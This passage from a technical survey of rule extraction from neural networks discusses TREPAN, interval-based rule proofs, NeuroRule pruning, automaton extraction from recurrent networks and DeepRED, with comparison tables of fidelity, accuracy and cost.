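unanimous answers, where z depends on the level of confidence. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, allowed 5% for exceptions and a 5% chance of error, which makes z about 1.645 and the number of answers 52. A leaf can thus hide a small share of exceptions. Growth also stops when the tree reaches a size that the user has chosen. As the tree grows, TREPAN can measure the fidelity of each version on examples held back for the purpose, and return the best one.

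Craven tested the method on six tasks: finding protein-coding regions in bacterial DNA, diagnosing heart disease, predicting the stresses in English words (NETtalk), recognising promoters, diagnosing telephone faults, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. For the telephone task, TREPAN had to describe ensembles of 20 networks, with nearly 11,000 weights and biases per ensemble on average. It considered at least 10,000 inputs at each node and could use up to 31 tests. The table gives averages, with accuracy and fidelity measured on held-out real examples.

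| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree | Conditions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 153.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 15.5 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| NETtalk | 87.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 87.8 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 7.0 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
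| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 35.0 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 11.2 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, and the difference was significant on the first three tasks and on telephone faults. Craven had chosen tasks on which networks do better than trees, because otherwise there is little reason to extract a tree from the network.

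Craven's claim that TREPAN's trees are generally as easy to understand as ordinary ones is doubtful for the promoter trees, whose 12 or so tests contain over 100 conditions, compared with seven in C4.5's trees. Craven and Shavlik's earlier paper used 1,000 inputs per node and at most 15 tests, and its promoter trees had about 24 conditions and a fidelity of 85.7%. The two versions of TREPAN also differ in other ways, but a gain of 3.4 percentage points in fidelity does not seem to justify the longer trees.

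With m sampled inputs, n features and at most v values per feature, the time TREPAN takes to expand a node grows no faster than m²n³v². Doubling the number of features multiplies this bound by eight, but squares the size of a table of all binary inputs. Craven considered labelling every possible input and fitting a tree to the full table, but most real tasks have far too many possible inputs, or infinitely many. He admits that TREPAN has no strong guarantee on how much computation it needs to reach a given level of fidelity.

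### Proving rules with intervals

A tree gives an answer for every input, but none of its paths is guaranteed to be correct. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun wanted rules that he could prove. His validity-interval analysis gives every unit an interval from the lowest to the highest output it might have. To test a rule, the method assumes that the rule's condition holds and its conclusion fails, then looks for a contradiction.

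For the rule "if a and b, the example unit fires", the contradiction is immediate: the total would have to be at most 2.5, but it can't be below 3. For the rule "if a, the unit fires", the method sets a to 1, lets the other inputs lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and again assumes a total of at most 2.5. This only forces b to be at most 0.75. The method narrows the interval for b, finds no contradiction and leaves the rule unproved. (It is in fact false.)

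In a network with hidden layers, the method treats one layer of weights at a time. Because the sigmoid function always rises, any limit on a unit's output can be converted into a limit on its weighted sum, so all the limits become linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under such limits, then gives new bounds for each unit. Forward passes can narrow the intervals of later layers and backward passes can narrow those of earlier ones, but neither can widen an interval.

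The backward passes make the method much stronger. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two hidden units output σ(4x − 2) and σ(2 − 4x), and an output unit fires when their sum exceeds 0.9. The hidden outputs always sum to 1, so the output unit always fires. A forward pass alone can't show this, because it only bounds each hidden output between 0.12 and 0.88, which allows a sum as low as 0.24. Craven explains that an earlier interval method of Gallant's had this weakness.

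Thrun's method assumes that the output unit stays off, so the hidden outputs add up to at most 0.9. Neither is below 0.12, so neither can be above 0.78. This confines x to between 0.18 and 0.82, which raises the lower limit on both hidden outputs to 0.22 and reduces the upper limit to 0.68. After two more rounds, no value of x is left, which proves the rule.

The method can still fail to prove a true rule. Because it handles each layer of weights separately, it may allow for combinations of hidden outputs that no input can produce. Thrun calls the resulting intervals "overly careful". He considered replacing linear programming with a technique that analyzes several layers together, but warned that an efficient version might accept false rules.

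The analysis only checks rules, so they have to be generated separately. Thrun describes two ways of doing this. The first starts with a condition that covers a single input of known class and widens it gradually for as long as the proof succeeds. The second starts with a general rule, such as "everything is in class C", and splits it into narrower ones whenever the proof fails.

He tried the first on a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule declared the arm safe whenever the second joint was at no more than 90.5° and the third at no more than 27.3°, whatever the other three joints were doing. It covered 17.1% of all configurations. But later rules covered less and less:

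| Rules extracted | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each rule describes a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, so no finite number of rules can cover every case. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact, accurate rules exist for every network.

Checking one rule this way requires two extra numbers per unit but no list of cases. However, the number of rules to propose and check for a complete description can grow without limit.

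### Pruning, clustering and added subnetworks

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, simplified the network before listing its remaining cases. One of their tests used 1,000 artificial records of people, each with nine attributes such as age, salary and size of loan. Group A contained people under 40 who earned $50,000–100,000, people aged 40–59 who earned $75,000–125,000, and people aged 60 and over who earned $25,000–75,000. The researchers turned the attributes into 86 binary inputs and trained a network with four hidden units. A table of every combination of 86 binary values would have about 8 × 10²⁵ rows.

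Their method, NeuroRule, has five steps:

1. Prune the network. Training penalises large weights, so many links end up with little influence. The program removes the weakest, retrains the network and repeats this for as long as accuracy stays above a chosen level, here 90%. In the example, 17 links, seven inputs and three hidden units remained.
2. Cluster the outputs of each hidden unit. These can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but the program groups nearby values and replaces each group by its average. If accuracy falls too far, it uses smaller groups. The three hidden units ended up with three, two and three values.
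3. List every combination of these values, 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 in all, and write rules for the network's answers. Five combinations led to group A, and three rules covered them.
4. For each hidden value in those rules, list the inputs that produce it. The three hidden units had four, two and five inputs, which makes at most 16 + 4 + 32 = 52 patterns.
5. Substitute the input rules into the hidden-unit rules, and drop any that no record could satisfy.

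The result was four rules equivalent to the original definition of group A. C4.5 produced 18 rules for the same data, with 96% test accuracy.

The third and fourth steps are exhaustive searches. Pruning and clustering make them feasible in this example, but ten hidden units with three values each would have 59,049 combinations, and a hidden unit with k inputs has up to 2^k input patterns.

*Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) describes a program that trains an extra network to replace any hidden unit that still has too many inputs after pruning. The extra network has the same inputs as the hidden unit, a new hidden layer, and one output for each of the unit's clustered values. The program trains it to predict which value the hidden unit will take, prunes it, and extracts rules from it in the same way. If one of the new hidden units has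 too many inputs, the program splits that unit too. Lu and colleagues needed this step for only one problem, a genetic task with 60 attributes. The method combines added data structures with exhaustive search, since the program adds a network to reduce the number of cases it must enumerate.

*A connectionist approach to generating oblique decision trees* describes a variant that instead fits a decision tree to the hidden outputs of a pruned network. Each hidden output depends on a weighted sum of inputs, so the tree's tests become oblique rules.

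It is uncertain how well NeuroRule's rules describe the original network, because the program extracts them from a network it has pruned, retrained and rounded, and Lu and colleagues report accuracy rather than agreement with the network as first trained. On eight artificial tasks, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5's decision trees on three, less accurate on four and equally accurate on one. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu call their rules comparable with those of decision trees in accuracy, number and length. Craven objects that their approach assumes too much about how the network was built and trained.

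The costs of the methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it adds | What it enumerates | Time | Memory | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | a decision tree and a model of the inputs | a sample of inputs at each node | up to about m²n³v² per node | the tree and its samples | no |
| Validity-interval analysis | an interval for every unit | candidate rules | two linear programs per unit and pass, for each rule | two numbers per unit, plus the rules | each proved rule is, but some inputs may have no rule |
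| NeuroRule | a pruned and rounded network, sometimes with subnetworks | combinations of hidden values; input patterns of each hidden unit | d^h combinations for h units with d values, up to 2^k patterns per unit, plus retraining | the lists of cases | no |

### How a tree depends on its sample

The main objection to fitted trees is that they depend on the sample used to fit them. Suppose symptoms c and d always occur together in the hospital example from the introduction. Their weights then cancel out, and the unit fires exactly when a and b are both true. A single test would match the unit on every real patient. But TREPAN draws c and d separately, so it would generate patients with only one of these symptoms and could add tests to classify combinations that never occur.

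Something like this happened with the telephone data, where many features depend on one another. Craven measured a fidelity of 89.3% with invented inputs and over 95% with the training examples alone. But leaving out the invented inputs made the trees clearly less faithful on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. Drawing inputs evenly from the whole input space, regardless of how common they are, lowered fidelity on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults.

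Dancey (2008) developed a similar method, ExTree, in *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*. On an artificial task, its fidelity and accuracy both rose with the number of invented inputs. Adding queries evidently helps when the invented inputs are realistic, but the telephone result suggests that it can do harm when the inputs are unrealistic.

Craven replied that TREPAN favours common inputs on purpose. He expected that in many tasks no small tree could match the network everywhere, so he wanted the tree to be most faithful where data are likely to occur. He also measured fidelity on real examples, so a poor sample of invented inputs could not inflate the score. His reply is a good answer for someone who will use the tree on similar cases, but it is less helpful to an auditor looking for rare failures, or when the inputs change, as they would if the hospital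 began to see patients who have c but not d.

Craven also found that many disagreements between a tree and its network occurred where the network only slightly favoured one answer. He fitted trees to two networks that other researchers had trained without rule extraction in mind. One controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether each lift should stop or continue. A tree with four tests agreed with it in 89–92% of situations, and in most of the others the network gave the two actions almost equal ratings. The other network predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. A tree with five tests agreed with it on only about 80% of days, yet trading on the tree's predictions earned about as much as trading on the network's. The lift result is stronger evidence because it compares individual decisions, whereas quite different trades can earn similar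 profits.

Thrun's intervals can sometimes prove that a rule has no exceptions, which sampling can't do. He suggested taking candidate rules from a decision-tree program and testing them against the network. Any rule that passes is true of the network, even if it came from an unrepresentative sample. Craven had used queries about whole regions of inputs in an earlier algorithm, but chose single inputs for TREPAN because they take less computation and work with almost any model. He also noted that interval methods may confirm only rules that are narrower than necessary.

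### When fidelity and accuracy conflict

Where a network errs, extracted rules can match either the network or the right answer, but not both. Zhou identified this dilemma in 2004, and better sampling doesn't remove it. He had encountered it with an algorithm that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy under one setting, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy under another. He could not tell from the standard measures which to prefer.

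Rules with 100% fidelity have the same accuracy as the network. Rules with 100% accuracy agree with the network only when it is correct, so their fidelity equals the network's accuracy. On promoters, a perfect classifier with no connection to the network would therefore agree with it 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.1% for TREPAN's tree. On protein coding, both figures are 94.1%. Fidelity of around 90% may therefore be weak evidence that a tree has captured what is specific to the network.

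Craven's figures also show how often the conflict arises. When there are only two classes, the tree and the network agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. The share of examples on which both are right is then

(network accuracy + tree accuracy + fidelity − 1)/2

and the other shares follow by subtraction. Four of Craven's tasks have two classes.

| Task | Examples on which tree and network disagree | Share of disagreements where the network is right | Share of the network's errors that the tree repeats |
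|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 5.9% | 58% | 58% |
| Heart disease | 4.0% | 66% | 91% |
| Promoters | 10.9% | 65% | 59% |
| Voting | 3.2% | 64% | 85% |

Zhou's conflict arises only when the tree is right and the network is wrong, which is the case in 34–42% of their disagreements. In the rest, the tree is mistaken, and correcting it would raise both fidelity and accuracy. The last column matters most to an auditor. The heart-disease trees repeat nine in ten of the network's errors, but someone who relied on the promoter trees would miss about four in ten.

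## Finite automata for recurrent networks (1992–2026)

The methods described so far work on networks with a fixed list of inputs. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time, and carries a list of numbers called its hidden state from each step to the next. At step t it computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

where x is the symbol, h the hidden state and y the output. Because the output depends on everything the network has read, rules for it need some form of memory. A finite automaton provides this, since its rules refer to a current state as well as to the next symbol.

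### Why sequences need rules with memory

Suppose a network has to accept only strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Changing any symbol changes the right answer, so a rule about strings of length n has to mention all n symbols. Half of the 2ⁿ strings of that length have an even number of 1s, and each needs its own rule. Strings of ten symbols need 512 rules, and no finite list covers every length.

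An automaton needs only two states and four rules:

| Current state | Next symbol is 0 | Next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start here; accept) | stay in Even | go to Odd |
| Odd (reject) | stay in Odd | go to Even |

For example, these states can arise in a network with a single hidden value h, which starts at 0. Reading a 0 changes h to σ(8h − 4) and reading a 1 changes it to σ(4 − 8h), where σ is the sigmoid function. The network accepts a string if h ends below 0.5.

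| String | Hidden value | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | accept |
| 0 | 0.018 | accept |
| 1 | 0.982 | reject |
| 00 | 0.021 | accept |
| 01 | 0.979 | reject |
| 10 | 0.979 | reject |
| 11 | 0.021 | accept |

The hidden values form two groups. If we split the range at 0.5 and follow one value from each half, we get the four rules above. In this case we can also prove that the automaton agrees with the network on strings of every length. When h is below 0.5, 8h − 4 is negative, so a 0 keeps h below 0.5 and a 1 takes it above. When h is above 0.5, a 0 keeps it above and a 1 takes it below. With hundreds of hidden values, finding the right places to split is much harder.

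### How large an exact automaton can be

Computers store each hidden value in a limited number of bits, so an exact automaton always exists in principle. A network with D hidden values of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) possible hidden states, and each of these can be one state of the automaton.

For D = 10 and k = 8, that makes 2⁸⁰ states, or about 10²⁴. A program that worked through a million states a second would need about 38 billion years. Most of the states may be unreachable or redundant. A standard minimisation algorithm merges equivalent states, which are states that lead to the same answers for every possible continuation. It would reduce an 8-bit version of the parity network from as many as 256 states to two. But the algorithm needs a complete list of states to start from, and a larger network has too many to list.

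### Dividing the hidden space into cells

The earliest methods grouped similar hidden states together. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies the product of a hidden value and an input:

new Sᵢ = σ(Σ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ Iₖ)

Here S stands for the hidden values. Only the input I for the current symbol is 1 and the others are 0, so each symbol in effect has its own set of weights. The extraction works as follows:

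1. Divide the range of each hidden value into q equal parts. With N hidden values, this gives q^N cells.
2. Starting from the initial hidden state, feed in each possible symbol and record which cell the network moves to.
3. Do the same from every newly reached cell, using the hidden state that first reached it, until no new cells appear.
4. Treat each cell as a state, and merge equivalent states.

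In one test, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random ten-state automaton, which they did not look at. They trained networks with six or ten hidden units on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Extraction recovered the correct automaton from one ten-unit network with q = 2, and from a six-unit network with q = 2, 3 or 4. Other values of q each gave a different automaton, usually with more than 100 states. The researchers chose the small automaton that kept reappearing, which was the correct one.

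The networks made errors on up to about 1% of the 65,535 test strings, while the automaton made none. The automaton therefore described the language better than it described the network, much as the MofN rules for DNA did not reproduce many of their network's errors.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute errors on long strings to unstable hidden states. This can happen in the parity network if we replace the 8 and 4 in its formulas with 3 and 1.5. A string of 0s then moves the hidden value towards 0.5 (0.18, 0.28, 0.34, 0.38, ...). With exact arithmetic it would never reach 0.5, but after about 60 symbols the gap is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent reliably, and the hidden value no longer distinguishes even from odd. Splitting the range at 0.5 would still produce the two-state automaton, but that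 automaton would no longer describe the network's behaviour correctly.

The number of cells is a more practical problem. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav report in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) that Omlin and Giles demonstrated the cell method on networks with eight hidden values. Weiss and colleagues tried it on networks with layers of 50 to 500 units. Even with q = 2, 50 hidden values give 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, often with more than 60,000 states, and almost every string of length 1,000 reached a missing transition.

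### Clustering the hidden states

Clustering produces far fewer states because it covers only the hidden states that the network reaches. The usual algorithm, k-means, places k centres among a sample of hidden states, assigns each hidden state to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each group becomes a state of the automaton.

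The user has to choose k in advance, and too small a k merges states that should be separate. Grouping hidden states by closeness may also put together states that lead to different answers later. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, therefore uses a method called CrySSMEx, which groups hidden states by how the network behaves after reaching them.

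Das and Mozer built the clustering into training with a system called DOLCE. It treats each hidden state as one of a finite set of true states plus noise from inaccurate weights, and tries to recover the true state. This should make an automaton easier to extract, but it doesn't help with a network already trained in the ordinary way.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Weiss and colleagues used L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning regular languages (the languages that finite automata can recognise), so they didn't have to choose the number of cells or clusters in advance. L* needs answers to membership queries (does a given string belong to the language?) and equivalence queries (is a proposed automaton correct?). If the automaton is incorrect, the answer must include a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies.

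The Tomita grammars, seven small languages that have served as a standard test since 1982, provide a convenient example. The fourth contains every string of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. L* starts with the empty string, 0 and 1. All three belong to the language, so it proposes a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The string 000 is a counterexample, and from it L* works out that it should test the endings 0 and 00:

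| Beginning | With nothing added | With 0 added | With 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

Beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, so the automaton needs at least four states. Adding one more symbol to any of these beginnings gives a row that is already in the table, so L* proposes a four-state automaton, which is correct.

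Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are much harder because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a second approximation, made by dividing the hidden space into cells. They start with a single cell and split it only when necessary. For the parity network, the comparison goes like this:

1. L* proposes the two-state automaton.
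2. The program runs the automaton and the network side by side. Before any input, the automaton is in Even and the hidden value is 0. After a 1, the automaton is in Odd and the hidden value is 0.982, which is still in the only cell.
3. One cell can't correspond to two states that behave differently, so either the automaton or the division into cells is wrong. The program looks for an ending that separates Even from Odd (the empty ending is enough) and runs the network on both strings.
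4. If the network disagreed with the automaton on either string, that string would be a counterexample for L*. Since they agree, the program splits the cell between 0.982 and the earlier values. It finds the boundary with a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points.
5. The comparison starts again with two cells. It finds no conflict, and the program accepts the automaton.

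Each split normally adds only one cell, however many hidden values there are. Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the automaton actually disagree. But acceptance means only that the two approximations agree, and both could be wrong about the network.

To make early mistakes less likely, the program cuts the space along ten dimensions at once in its first split, giving up to 1,024 cells, and checks a few extra strings. Without these precautions, it usually accepted the first automaton that L* proposed, and average fidelity on strings of length 1,000 was only 55–74%.

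### Results on easy and hard languages

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)* gives the fullest comparison of methods. The query method recovered the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita grammars in under a second. Answering the equivalence queries with random strings also worked on all seven, in about ten seconds each. These languages need at most five states, which makes them too easy to show which method is better.

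The researchers also trained 180 networks on random automata with five or ten states. They used two common designs, LSTM and GRU, whose gates control how much of the hidden state changes at each step. The table gives averages over ten networks for automata with ten states and three symbols, with fidelity measured on strings of length 1,000.

| Network | Queries | Equal cells (q = 2) | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
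| LSTM, 100 units per layer | 21 s, 23 states, 99% | 500 s, 83,402 states, 100% on the 2% of strings it covers | 63 s, 12 states, 74% |
| LSTM, 500 units per layer | 16 s, 10 states, 100% | 500 s, 64,720 states, covers no strings | 251 s, 12 states, 89% |
| GRU, 100 units per layer | 14 s, 23 states, 100% | 500 s, 103,488 states, 100% on the 6% of strings it covers | 27 s, 11 states, 94% |
| GRU, 500 units per layer | 12 s, 10 states, 100% | 500 s, 82,378 states, covers no strings | 93 s, 10 states, 98% |

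The cell method hit its 500-second time limit in all four rows. For GRU networks trained on five-state automata, k-means was about as faithful as the query method.

Strings of balanced parentheses are a harder test because no finite automaton can recognise them at every depth of nesting. On two networks trained on this language, most counterexamples led L* to an automaton that handled one more level, and L* reached eight levels within 400 seconds. When random strings were used to find counterexamples instead, L* reached only two levels for one network and three for the other. If an automaton and a network agree on 1,000 random strings, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 0.3% of strings drawn in the same way. But random strings of letters and parentheses hardly ever contain balanced nesting, so this agreement is weak evidence that the two also agree on nested strings.

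The query method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the extracted automaton did not explain the network's behavior. After 178 seconds, L* produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings.

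Another network had to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. L* proposed the correct automaton for this language after 9.5 seconds. It took another 85 seconds to find that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". By the end of the 400-second run, the automaton had grown to 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of sampled strings. The first automaton is more useful for learning the language, but auditing the network would require the 118-state one.

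Extra time does not always help much. For a group of LSTM networks that had learned their task badly, raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased fidelity from 85% to 90%, while the average automaton grew from 116 states to 810. L* spent most of the time filling in its table of answers.

### Sequences of numbers

L* tests every state with every symbol, so it can't work directly on real-number inputs. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) uses automata whose transitions carry intervals, such as "if the state is A and the next number is between −10 and 0, go to B". The program learns from recorded runs of the network, without querying it further.

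The user first divides the possible inputs into classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. The program builds a tree with one branch for each sequence of classes in the recordings, and widens the intervals to fit the numbers it finds. With each state it stores a box, which gives a range for every hidden value. It then merges states that give the same answer and have similar hidden states, meaning that

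1 − cos(angle between the centres of their boxes)

is below a chosen threshold.

Slimi and colleagues tested this on numerical versions of the Tomita grammars. The fourth, for example, forbids three negative numbers in a row. Their automata had one to four states, took a few seconds to extract and agreed with the networks on every test string. But whether a string belongs to one of these languages depends only on which of two ranges each number falls in. Once the numbers are sorted into those ranges, the task is the same as with 0s and 1s, and the automata were the same size. It is not yet clear how well the method works when nobody knows the right classes in advance. It may be possible to tell from the recordings that the classes are too coarse, because two runs with the same classes will have different answers.

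The table below compares the methods' computational requirements for D hidden values and an alphabet of s symbols. The second column lists only what each method builds to produce the automaton, since the automaton itself is the finished set of rules.

| Method | What it adds | What it enumerates | Time | Memory | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state per hidden state | nothing | all hidden states, up to 2^(kD) | up to s × 2^(kD) steps | every state and transition | yes |
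| Equal cells | a division into q^D cells | cells reached from the start | up to s × q^D steps | cells reached and their transitions | not in general |
| k-means | k clusters | a sample of hidden states | grows with the sample, k and D | the sample and k centres | not in general |
| Queries | a table of answers and a division into cells | strings chosen by L*; cells reached | polynomial for L* if the language is regular, plus the comparisons | the table and the cells | not guaranteed |
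| Interval automata | a tree with a box for each state | recorded runs | a few seconds in tests | the tree and its boxes | not guaranteed |

### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen (1994) argued that extraction can produce automata that have no basis in the network. The cell method returns an automaton for any network and any finite division of its hidden space, so getting one does not by itself show that it has a basis in the network.

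One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A, B or C, depending on which third of the range the number is in. Starting from 0.1, the numbers are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and the outputs are A, A, B, C, B, A, and so on. If we use the thirds as cells, the first step goes from cell A to cell A. The cell method finds no new cell, so it stops and returns a one-state automaton that outputs A forever.

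Smaller cells may only postpone the problem. Kolen described a recurrent network with three hidden units and followed 1,000 hidden states that started within 0.01 of one point. After 17 steps some gave one output and some the other, and after 50 they had spread across the whole region the network operates in. In such a network, hidden states in the same cell will eventually give different outputs, however small the cell is.

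He also argued that the observer's choice of regions can determine what kind of machine a system appears to be. Suppose we watch a dot on a spinning wheel and note at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of about the same length. The sequences from wheels of all speeds together form a context-free language, which is too complex for a finite automaton. If we divide the same wheels into three regions instead of two, the sequences form a context-sensitive language, which is more complex still.

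Kolen accepted that this objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants an automaton and will discard the network. Giles and colleagues were in that position with their unknown language, and they could check the result against the original. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to know how the network itself works.

One reply is that trained networks often do behave like automata. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes networks that were trained only on short strings but often classified every test string correctly, even at lengths of up to 1,000. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) studied extraction from second-order networks. Weiss and colleagues cite it as evidence that the cell method describes such networks reasonably well, provided the cells capture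 the important differences between hidden states.

The query method is less open to this objection because L* creates separate states only when the network classifies actual strings differently, so a badly chosen cell can't add a false state. But the cells still affect when the search stops. If they are too coarse, the program may accept an automaton that is too small, as it often did without the initial ten-way split.

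Neither reply shows that a small automaton exists for every network. Wiles, Blair and Bodén point out in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process. Because a computer has limited precision, some finite automaton exactly matches its version of the network, but that automaton may be far too large to read.

The best evidence that a network can contain an automaton comes from watching one form. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 ReLU units on the parity of all strings up to length ten. At intervals during training, they extracted an automaton by giving each string its own state and then merging the states of strings that produced the same hidden state. The first automata had few states and arbitrary outputs. The automaton then grew into a tree with a separate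 state for every training string. As the training error reached zero, the states began to merge. Once the automaton was finite, the network could also handle strings far longer than those it was trained on, in tests with strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

They explain the merging by the way training adjusts the weights. If two nearby hidden states need the same outputs and one already produces them, moving the other closer to it reduces the error. According to their theory, two states merge only if they need the same outputs after every continuation in the training data and

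C < N × G^(n − m)

where N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings that lead to the states. G is below 1 and measures how much the initial weights shrink the distance between hidden states at each step, and C depends on the design of the network. The right-hand side grows with N and m, and when n is less than m it also grows as G gets smaller. More data and small initial weights therefore encourage merging, and the states for longer strings merge first. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and every pair agreed on all future outputs.

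This answers Kolen's objection for the parity network, because strings that share a hidden state fall in the same group wherever an observer draws the boundaries. It is less clear how far the result extends, because the theory covers only pairs of nearby states and leaves out everything else that happens during training. The email network's perfect test score also suggests that a network can do well on ordinary test data without forming a small automaton.

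## Rule sets for networks with many layers (2016–2026)

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a single automaton can describe all its steps. In a deep feedforward network, each layer has its own weights. An extraction method has to rewrite a rule about the last hidden layer as rules about the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs. The number of rules can multiply with each rewrite.

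### How substitution multiplies rules

Suppose a network fires when an odd number of its eight binary inputs are 1. It can work this out in stages. Four units p, q, r and s each look at one pair of inputs and are on when exactly one of the pair is 1. A unit u is on when exactly one of p and q is on, and a unit v does the same for r and s. The output fires when exactly one of u and v is on. (A real network needs an extra layer of units for each stage, but this doesn't change the rules.)

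Two rules describe the output in terms of u and v:

- if u and not v, the network fires;
- if v and not u, the network fires.

To rewrite the first rule, we replace "u" with its two rules, "p and not q" and "q and not p", and "not v" with its two, "r and s" and "neither r nor s". We can combine either rule for "u" with either rule for "not v", which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules, and the other output rule gives four more. Each of these eight rules has four conditions, and each condition has two rules about the inputs, so the next substitution turns every rule into 2⁴ = 16.

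| Rules refer to | Rules | Conditions per rule | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p, q, r and s | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| the eight inputs | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |

Another stage, for 16 inputs, would increase the number of rules to 32,768. In general, if a rule has t conditions and each condition has r rules in the layer below, substitution replaces the rule with r^t rules. The new rules are also longer, so t is larger at the next step.

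Parity needs all 128 rules, but substitution can also produce thousands of rules when a handful would do.

### DeepRED

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, knew of no earlier extraction method that anyone had tested on networks with several hidden layers. They extended CRED, which fits decision trees to a single hidden layer. DeepRED deals with one class at a time:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every unit.
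2. Fit a tree with C4.5 that predicts, from the last hidden layer, whether the network chooses the class. Turn its paths into rules with conditions such as "unit 2 is above 0.5".
3. For each different condition in those rules, fit another tree that predicts from the previous layer whether the condition holds. Continue back to the inputs.
4. Starting from the output, substitute each layer's rules into the rules for the layer above. After each substitution, delete contradictory rules (such as "x₁ is below 0.1 and above 0.2") and redundant conditions.

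The trees choose the thresholds, and one unit can have several, so DeepRED doesn't have to treat units as simply on or off.

The researchers built one of the test networks by hand, with five hidden layers, to compute the parity of eight bits. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules with 1,024 conditions that matched the network perfectly. The pedagogical baseline, a C4.5 tree fitted to the network's outputs on the same examples, never did better than chance.

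DeepRED succeeded because it could learn each stage separately. A tree that uses only the eight inputs needs examples of all 256 combinations, whereas a tree for one pair needs only four. For parity with four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough because they include every combination of the first pair and of the second.

Results were mixed on two artificial tasks with five features. One task compared real-valued features with each other, which is awkward for a tree that tests one feature at a time. On that task, DeepRED's best rules were more faithful than the baseline's and much shorter. The other task suited a tree, and the baseline's rules were much more faithful and much shorter than DeepRED's. Giving DeepRED more training examples did not reliably improve its rules.

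DeepRED often failed to finish. Of 141 runs with various settings, 54 exceeded the memory limit of 10,000 megabytes and 11 exceeded the time limit of 24 hours. Memory usually ran out during the merging step. The hardest case was a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from other digits using 784 pixels. Only four of the 21 runs on this network finished, all after a pruning step had removed inputs the network did not need.

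### Retraining the network before extraction

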